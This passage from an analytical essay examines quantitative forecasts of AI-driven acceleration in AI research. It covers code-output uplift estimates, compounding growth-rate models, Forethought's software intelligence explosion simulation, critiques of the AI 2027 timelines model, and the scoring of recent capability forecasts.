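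But some of the code that people would otherwise have skipped is not trivial. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5, and he thought it was probably above 2. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa was reading too much into a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb–Douglas formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

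### From 8 times to 45 times

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before a planned sale of shares, and soon amended it. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the amended filing reports that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September.

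Under Kwa's formula, 45 times as much code implies an uplift of 45^0.5, or 6.7, and a research speed-up of 6.7^0.55, or about 2.8. Code output rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, while the estimated pace of research rose from 1.8 to 2.8 times the old level.

This estimate is much less robust than the one for 8 times. Kwa worked out approximately how the uplift *U* changes as σ moves away from 1:

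change in ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when *M* is about 7.4. It is 0.08 when *M* is 8 and 3.4 when *M* is 45, so the uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to σ at 45 as at 8. The approximation is good only near σ = 1, so the next table gives solutions to the full formula.

| σ | Uplift if code rises 8× | Uplift if code rises 45× | Coding speed-up needed for 45× | Share of time on coding for 45× |
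|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550× | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 116× | 19% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45× | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.5 | 27× | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23× | 96% |

The uplift could be between 3.7 and 12.2, which means a research speed-up of 2 to 4 times. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would narrow this range considerably, since the top and bottom rows imply that they spend it very differently.

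The figure of 45 is harder to interpret than the figure of 8, because such a large jump in one quarter could partly reflect a change in what the company counts or in what kind of code its AI agents write. Kwa had warned that code might become more bloated once researchers no longer had time to read it. If only one new line in five is worth as much as an old one, the real increase is 9-fold and the uplift is 3.

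When other inputs limit the result, a large multiple on one input generally produces a smaller multiple in the result. The larger the input multiple, the less we know about how much smaller the result will be. Suppose AI raised code output 100,000-fold and changed nothing else. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 316 and a research speed-up of about 24. But the uplift is only 4 with σ at 0.5 and about 25,000 with σ at 2, so a forecaster who knew the increase in code exactly would still know very little about the increase in research.

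### If AI speeds up the other tasks too

The calculation so far assumes that AI helps only with code, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the uplift from 8 times as much code would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. If it made them 8 times as productive at everything else, the uplift would be 8.

There is some evidence that AI also helps with work other than coding. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with its best model as without AI. Code output was then 5.8 times its earlier level. For the Cobb–Douglas formula to give an uplift of 4, output from the rest of their work would have to have risen about 2.8-fold. Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower than the poll result.

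AI may also be getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So AI could already catch some mistakes of judgment, but it couldn't replace a researcher who was choosing well.

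The gains extend to other departments. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that sales staff closed more sales per person and the company processed more contracts as it adopted AI agents. Individual employees' output also rose after they started using new AI tools, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from hiring better people.

Kwa estimated that compute is also growing, by about 3-fold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that speeds up research about 1.6-fold a year even if researchers get no faster. If compute grew 8-fold over two years while the uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5 times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling and the extra chips for the rest.

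Even when every task gets done faster, someone still has to check the results. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. AI can do part of the checking, and Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

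## Models that multiply growth rates into a forecast

The easiest way to reach numbers like 100,000 is to multiply several growth rates and compound the product over several years. One essay uses this method to argue for an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The essay starts with training compute, which grows 5-fold a year, and multiplies it by a 3-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to get 15-fold growth in effective compute. It then multiplies by another 3 for improvements that developers make after the main training run, for a total of 45-fold a year.

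| Factors included | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | about 3,100× | 7.2 |
| Compute and algorithmic efficiency | 15× | about 760,000× | 4.3 |
| Compute, efficiency and later improvements | 45× | about 185 million× | 3.0 |

The factor for later improvements has the least evidence behind it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses almost the same three factors, attributes it to an informal estimate by Anthropic. Including this factor multiplies the five-year forecast by 243.

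These products also assume that AI will keep developing through current methods, since a wholly new method might not fit on the same scale. An earlier model published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which also measures progress in effective compute, assumes that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current methods.

### A 95-trillion-fold rise in research capacity

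The essay also estimated how many AI systems companies could run. If running a model of fixed ability gets 10 times cheaper each year and the compute for running models grows 2.5-fold, the number of copies can grow 25-fold a year. The essay argued that once AI matches human researchers, this would be like multiplying the number of researchers by 25 every year. At that rate, the number would grow 95-trillion-fold over a decade.

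A reader compared this figure, a 95-trillion-fold rise in research capacity in a supposedly conservative scenario, with the author's offer to bet that US GDP would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The reader thought that anyone who expected such a rise should bet on far more growth. The author replied that the figure was only an example of how fast exponential growth is. But the author had also written that the trends "show no signs of stopping", so the reader asked which claim was wrong.

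The reader was mistaken about the scenario. Forethought's paper, the source of the 25-fold rate, describes two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers. In the aggressive scenario, research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade. In the conservative one, it grows 5-fold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. But the reader was right to raise the issue, because an example of ten years' growth at 25-fold a year is useful only if such growth could last ten years.

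A better defense is that progress grows much more slowly than research effort. Forethought's model accounts for discoveries getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In the model, achieving a century of technological progress in a decade takes a 600-fold rise in research effort, while a 10 million-fold rise brings a little over three centuries. About 17,000 times more effort therefore yields only about three times as much progress. Someone could expect an enormous rise in research capacity and still make a cautious bet about GDP, especially since running experiments and building factories take time.

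The paper is also inconsistent about its lower figure, which is 10 million-fold in a table and 10 billion-fold in a later passage. The argument holds either way because it needs only a 10,000-fold increase, but a thousandfold discrepancy is easy to miss among numbers this large.

### How errors compound

Suppose a forecaster multiplies three factors that each grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or about 3.2-fold. Their product grows by 1.5 OOM a year and 7.5 OOM in five years, which is about 32 million-fold. Now suppose each rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year, and any error in a rate persists for all five years.

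The uncertainty in the total depends on how correlated the three errors are. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation after five years is 5 × 0.2 × √3, or about 1.7 OOM. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 5 × 0.2 × 3, or 3 OOM.

| | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 32 million× | 32 million× |
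| Standard deviation | 1.7 OOM | 3 OOM |
| Range within one standard deviation | 590,000× to 1.7 billion× | 32,000× to 32 billion× |
| Mean ÷ median | about 2,800 | about 23 billion |

The last row assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then far above the median because an error of 2 OOM upwards adds billions to the multiple, while an equal error downwards subtracts less than 32 million. In the independent case, the mean is about 90 billion-fold, and growth has only about a 2% chance of exceeding it. The mean of such a model mostly reflects its most extreme outcomes, so the median and a range are much more informative.

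### Double counting and linked factors

Multiplication also gives the wrong answer when it counts one improvement twice. The 25-fold growth in AI copies may have this problem. Its 10-fold factor is based partly on the fall in prices from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. Cheaper chips caused some of that fall, and they also help companies buy 2.5 times as much compute each year, which is the other factor.

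The number of copies that a given stock of chips can run depends on how many operations each copy needs. Tadepalli estimated that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the operations needed per copy fall about 3.2-fold a year. With that figure, the number of copies grows 8-fold a year and about a billion-fold in a decade, roughly 1/90,000 of the essay's total. Forethought also has a theoretical argument for the 10-fold figure, so 8-fold growth may be too low. But the disagreement about this one factor changes the ten-year total by almost 5 OOM.

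Factors can also influence each other. A critic of Forethought's paper pointed out that if algorithms improved more slowly, companies would probably invest less in chips too. Compute also affects algorithms, because researchers need it for experiments and because some efficiency gains appear only at large scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of the compute developers use for experiments. In that model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

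Suppose compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 5-fold to about 2.2-fold a year. A forecaster who treats efficiency as a separate factor growing 3-fold a year would expect effective compute to grow 6.7-fold a year, or about 14,000-fold in five years. But if efficiency growth depends on compute growth and also halves, to about 1.7-fold, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, or only about 870-fold in five years. This kind of dependence also makes errors in the growth rates correlated, so the wider range in the table above is often more realistic.

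### Forethought's simulation of automated AI research

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models some of these links directly. The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays constant and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Progress comes only from software, which here includes data and fine-tuning as well as algorithms.

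The core of the simulation is three equations:

- d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)
- *R* = (*bL*)^α × (*cC*)^(1−α)
- *L* = *d* × *S*

*S* is the level of software, *R* is the research input, *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and *C* is the compute for experiments. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, β accounts for discoveries getting harder, and α sets the relative importance of thinking and compute. The other letters are constants that set the starting pace. The third equation creates the feedback, since better software provides more AI labor for improving software.

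With compute fixed, these equations give a simple rule for how long software takes to double:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* = λα and *r* = λα ÷ β

The parameter *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling is faster than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. At Forethought's median values, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the one before.

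Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labor, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the increase in labor. Thirty times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast do 900 times as much thinking, but under the simulation's equations this speeds up software progress only about 15-fold. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10- to 28-fold. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

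### Estimating the returns to research

The value of *r* decides whether progress speeds up or slows down, and Forethought reached its median through a series of adjustments:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Measured gains in training efficiency for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
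| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before the simulation starts | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are partly guesses, and the final value is close to the threshold of 1. Forethought therefore used a wide range, with about 60% of the values above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had similarly found that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows.

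The critic of Forethought's earlier paper doubted that such evidence applies to general capability. The evidence came from four narrow fields: computer vision, learning efficiency in reinforcement learning, and programs for two kinds of mathematical problem. The data for the two machine-learning fields covered only ten and four years. It may be much easier to keep improving a program's image recognition than to keep improving an AI system's overall research ability.

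One of the paper's authors replied that returns need not fall faster in a broad field, and that a narrow one, such as checkers programs, may run out of good ideas sooner. This is plausible, but the measurements are still missing. The same author put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at perhaps 40%.

### What the limits on software do

Without a ceiling, the equations can give absurd results. Forethought assumed that software had recently doubled every three months, so an 8-fold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. If each later doubling takes 3.4% less time, infinitely many of them fit into about 11 months.

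Forethought prevents this by assuming "effective limits", a maximum level that software can reach. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the limit. With the median starting value of 1.2, *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then begins to slow. Forethought accepts that the real decline could be much faster or slower.

The distance to the limits is perhaps the weakest estimate in the simulation. Forethought guessed that the first fully automated researchers would need 2 to 6 OOM more training compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It listed seven ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and direct communication between AI systems. Multiplying the low estimates together gives 4 OOM, and multiplying the high estimates gives 14. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10, partly because it might have counted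 some gains more than once. Adding the initial 2 to 6 OOM gives a total of 6 to 16 OOM, although the largest historical gain Forethought could find was 2 OOM in three years.

One of Forethought's main conclusions is that AI progress won't be 30 times faster over a year unless there is a major change of method. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the limits are at most 16 years of progress away, since no run of the simulation could then produce 30 years of progress.

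### Years of progress as a unit

Forethought reports its results as the amount of recent AI progress that would fit into a shorter period:

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year results to 60% and 20%, and warns against trusting more than one significant digit. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually beforehand, the chance of 10 years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also uses more generous values for *r* and the limits.

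A software multiple would be harder to interpret than years of progress, because its size depends on the unit. Forethought counts software as doubling when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. By that measure, software improves 16-fold in a normal year. Measured by the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability, the same year's improvement is only 4-fold. Readers can also compare years of progress with past changes. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3.

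The conversion also assumes that software has produced half of recent progress and compute the other half. An 8-fold speed-up that lasted a year would bring eight years of software progress, which Forethought counts as four years of AI progress. If software's share had been 30%, those eight years would count as 2.4 years of AI progress.

This unit allows a comparison of the simulation with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Forethought estimates that effective compute has grown about 10-fold a year, so a 100,000-fold increase is five years of progress. In the simulation, the chance of five years of progress in one year is therefore between 57%, the chance of three years, and 18%, the chance of ten. These figures assume that AI has already taken over all of the research, so the overall chance is lower.

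A forecast in "years of progress" is meaningful only if the forecaster says which years set the pace. Forethought compares software progress with its pace from 2020 to 2024. Three years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could mean 18 points at the pace of models without reasoning, or 42 at the pace of reasoning models. Measuring in years of progress also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as before.

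### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group supported the story with a model for predicting when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its staff.

One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to an ordinary exponential and about the same to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

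In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a computational physicist, worked out the equation for the faster curve. With *t* in months, it is approximately:

time horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − *t* ÷ 45)^(−6.6)

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction. Neither the starting horizon nor the level needed for a superhuman coder affects that date. The table applies the equation to several cases. It assumes 2,000 hours of work a year and omits the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

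| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 37 months |
| 1 second | 10 years of work | 42 months |

The two forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon needed, but this changes the forecast date by less than eight months. Starting with a model 900 times worse adds only five more months.

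The result is much more sensitive to the 10% reduction. A 5% reduction makes the horizon infinite after 90 months, and a 15% reduction makes it infinite after 30. The original model used 10% in every run of the faster curve, and titotal found no good reason for that value. The model also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, despite the wide error bars on METR's measurements.

A curve that eventually reaches infinity could still be a reasonable approximation for a short period, as titotal accepted, and Forethought's equations behave similarly without their ceiling. The AI Futures Project argued that AI would one day beat people at tasks of any length, so a finite horizon must eventually stop making sense. That argument supports some faster-than-exponential curve but doesn't identify which one, and there are infinitely many, with different dates.

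The forecasters had also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Another of the forecasters' arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.

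In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted "a few outright errors" but rejected most of the criticisms. It compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can be useful preparation even if they don't predict the course of a war. It also argued that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic found moved one median date from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the predicted wait from the forecast's publication. The group still thought a much earlier date was possible, which is reasonable given how uncertain the inputs were. But the size of the correction supports titotal's complaint that the original model looked more rigorous than it was.

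### Effective compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December 2025. It calculates effective compute repeatedly instead of extending a fixed yearly multiple:

1. It multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. It uses effective compute to estimate how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.
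3. It combines that skill with coding labor and the compute available for experiments to get total research effort.
4. Research effort improves software efficiency, with each further gain harder to find, and the cycle repeats.

The earlier model ignored the diminishing returns in the last step. If AI doubled the pace of research, software in the model would improve twice as fast forever. When the group compared the two models at their median settings, the new one forecast the superhuman coder about five years later. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because the old model had a bug. Including experiment compute, assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and revising the parameters each added about one year.

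The AI Futures Model makes a software-only explosion look less likely than Forethought's simulation does. In its median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, compared with about 60% at the start of Forethought's. But the model also lets compute grow, so progress can still be fast even if doublings from taste alone would slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a more natural measure than Forethought's equivalent number of copies, though neither group has much data on how quickly AI's taste improves.

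In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project said its website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute. It explained that effective compute needs a separate measure of capability anyway, since researchers have to decide when two models are equally good. It also called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

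The model still assumes that each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. The index was at 161 and rising by 15 points a year when the group made the update. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year, as Forethought assumes, each OOM adds 15 points and a 100,000-fold increase adds 75. The Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied gained only about 9 points per OOM, and at that rate the same increase would add about 45. If each OOM adds only 9 points, effective compute must be growing about 46-fold a year for the index to rise by 15. This is very close to the essay's 45-fold, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck.

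The group also added two ways to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. Besides extrapolating METR's time horizons, it now extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But they share the rest of the model, and the same people chose their parameters, so an error in the common parts would shift all three dates.

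## How well the size of past jumps was forecast

Nobody can yet score the models' dates for 2027 and later, but the outcomes of many shorter-term forecasts about AI are already known. Comparing those forecasts with the outcomes shows how often people guessed the size of a jump correctly and whether they usually guessed too high or too low.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) gave the lowest forecasts. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but still too low. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

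| Measure | Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
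| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Todd made his two benchmark forecasts after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025. They were higher than most, but models beat both before the year ended. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

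The size of Todd's error on FrontierMath depends on the unit. The models' score was 2.9 times what he predicted, their failure rate was 11 times lower, and their odds of solving a problem were 33 times higher. None of these ratios is the factor by which he underestimated the models' mathematical ability. The error is easier to interpret as time, and Todd had expected models to reach 97% in 2030, so a score of 94% in September 2026 came more than three years early.

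He gave two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equal progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Both of those rises roughly double the odds of success, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by only 23%. Doubling a higher score can be a much larger jump, since going from 47% to 94% multiplies the odds by 18.

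These misses are correlated, because anyone who expected the pace of 2024 and 2025 to slow would have been too low on nearly every row of the table. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and several concern benchmarks that companies work hard to beat. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high.

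Still, the forecasting record is a reason to be careful about dismissing a claim of 100,000-fold improvement. The objections to that claim concern what the number measures and are not evidence that progress is slow. People who expected slow progress have recently forecast less accurately than those who expected fast progress. FrontierMath went from a hard test to a nearly solved one in about a year, which can be described without claiming a 100,000-fold change in capability.

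### Scoring "count the OOMs"

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast can be scored in parts because he gave separate rates for compute and algorithms. He expected about 0.5 OOM a year from each, starting from GPT-4.

The compute forecast has been very accurate. At the 0.5 OOM a year he predicted, the largest training run would have used 15 times as much compute as GPT-4 by July 2025 and 57 times as much by September 2026. Grok 4 used 24 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra about 45 times. Leading developers were somewhat ahead of his forecast in 2025 and slightly behind it a year later, but the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. He also expected compute to grow by a total of 2 to 3 OOM by the end of 2027. A run only 2.2 times the size of Astra's would reach the lower figure, but reaching the upper one would take a run 22 times as large.

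Efficiency is much harder to score because the estimates that cover recent years vary so widely. They range from 2.5-fold a year for reaching GPT-2's loss to 57-fold a year for catching up with an existing model, or from 0.4 to 1.8 OOM a year. His figure of 0.5 OOM a year is within that range, but so are rates more than three times as high.

Such a score can easily go wrong. A June 2025 review of his numbers multiplied published savings from better optimizers, mixture-of-experts designs and better data, and got a total gain of between 3.5-fold and 10-fold since GPT-4. GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, so this was about 0.2 to 0.4 OOM a year. The reviewer spread the gain over only 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year, which seemed to confirm the forecast. A commenter added that many new optimizers are claimed to offer large savings, but few developers adopt them. Multiplying the savings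 may also overstate the total, because those that Gundlach and colleagues tested were much smaller in combination than separately.

Nobody has a good way to measure "unhobbling". The same reviewer estimated it at 0.2 to 0.9 OOM a year, partly from changes in benchmark scores. For example, the reviewer counted a rise from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME mathematics competition as a 4.5-fold improvement. A ratio of two test scores is not a multiple of compute, and the reviewer admitted that the conversion was not rigorous.

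Aschenbrenner forecast another jump in capability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5 scores about 36 points above GPT-4, roughly two and a half times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This suggests a very large jump, but there is no comparable figure for GPT-2, and distances on the index are themselves doubtful. He also made the more concrete claim that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

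He was roughly right about revenue. He expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July. If he meant a single company, his forecast was too high, since Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion in September.

Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold claim depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the first stage of that speed-up arrived about when he expected. He predicted a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Aschenbrenner was forecasting algorithmic progress and METR was estimating progress in capability from all causes.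 The tenfold speed-up behind the 100,000-fold figure has not happened yet.

### The size of the Claude Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It published scores for its models on its own version of the capability index, which includes internal benchmarks. The scores of earlier models had risen in nearly a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored clearly above that line.

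Anthropic measured the change by fitting one line before a chosen model and a steeper one after it. The result depended heavily on which model it chose:

| Where the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is sensitive to small errors because it depends mostly on two models released 61 days apart. An error of 2 points in the gain between them would change the later slope by about 12 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.8. With the earlier break, the same error would change the ratio by about 0.35.

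The measured pace of progress also depends on release dates. From Anthropic's chart, one analyst estimated scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 8 points in two months is about 3 times the old pace. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the gain would have been only about 2 times the old pace.

It is safer to state the jump as an amount of earlier progress. At 15.7 points a year, 8 points take about six months, so Mythos Preview arrived roughly four months early. Anthropic also compared it with a line fitted to its earlier leading models, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. These figures agree fairly well, and neither requires a guess about when a new trend began. Anthropic clearly made an unusually large gain on its own tests, worth about half a year of its previous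 progress. In April, it was much less certain whether a new trend had begun and how steep it was.

For the whole field, the jump was smaller. Todd reported an outside estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the public index, perhaps slightly less. Epoch AI's trend for that week was 159.6, with a 90% range of 156.7 to 164.2, so the model was near the expected frontier. A reader pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's own figures, so it is not an independent test. Still, the same model could be a big step for Anthropic and an ordinary one for the field, because Opus 4.6 had been 2 points below the public trend.

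Todd's preferred explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company cannot repeat such an increase every two months. Anthropic credited human research and said AI had helped little.

### Whether the faster trend held

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above Anthropic's old line. That is weak evidence against a lasting change, because Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was not meant to be Anthropic's best model.

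Results from the following months rule out the steepest version of the trend. The best model scored about 161 in April. Growth of 67 points a year would have raised that to about 185 by mid-August, and growth of 29 points a year to about 171. The best public model was still Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The two indexes have different scales, and Epoch AI's includes only models it could test, but these differences can't explain a gap of more than 20 points.

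Task lengths also grew more slowly than the steepest trend implied. The analyst who had read the chart calculated that time horizons would double every month if progress stayed about three times as fast, but called this unlikely. The horizon at 80% reliability had reached 3 hours in April, so monthly doubling would have taken it to 192 hours by October. Late that month, Todd still thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

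The gentler version has matched later evidence better. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny reports that they estimated scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is very close to the 1.86 from the earlier break, while 4.28 is well outside the interval. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

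METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

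A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled its pace once, OpenAI in 2024 with its reasoning models and Anthropic in late 2025. Each company led the field after speeding up, so people saw the frontier accelerate twice, but the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024.

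The public scores broadly fit this account. Anthropic's scores rose by about 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and by about 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. The second rate is uncertain because it covers less than seven months. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up came largely from training methods that OpenAI already had, and it should not keep growing. If METR is right that AI now causes most of the speed-up, further acceleration is more likely. METR also thought that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025, so both explanations may be partly true.

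### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

METR's estimate had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts had already moved several times. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. About half the reasons for the change were new data, such as results for Opus 4.6, and the rest were changes of judgment. For example, Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

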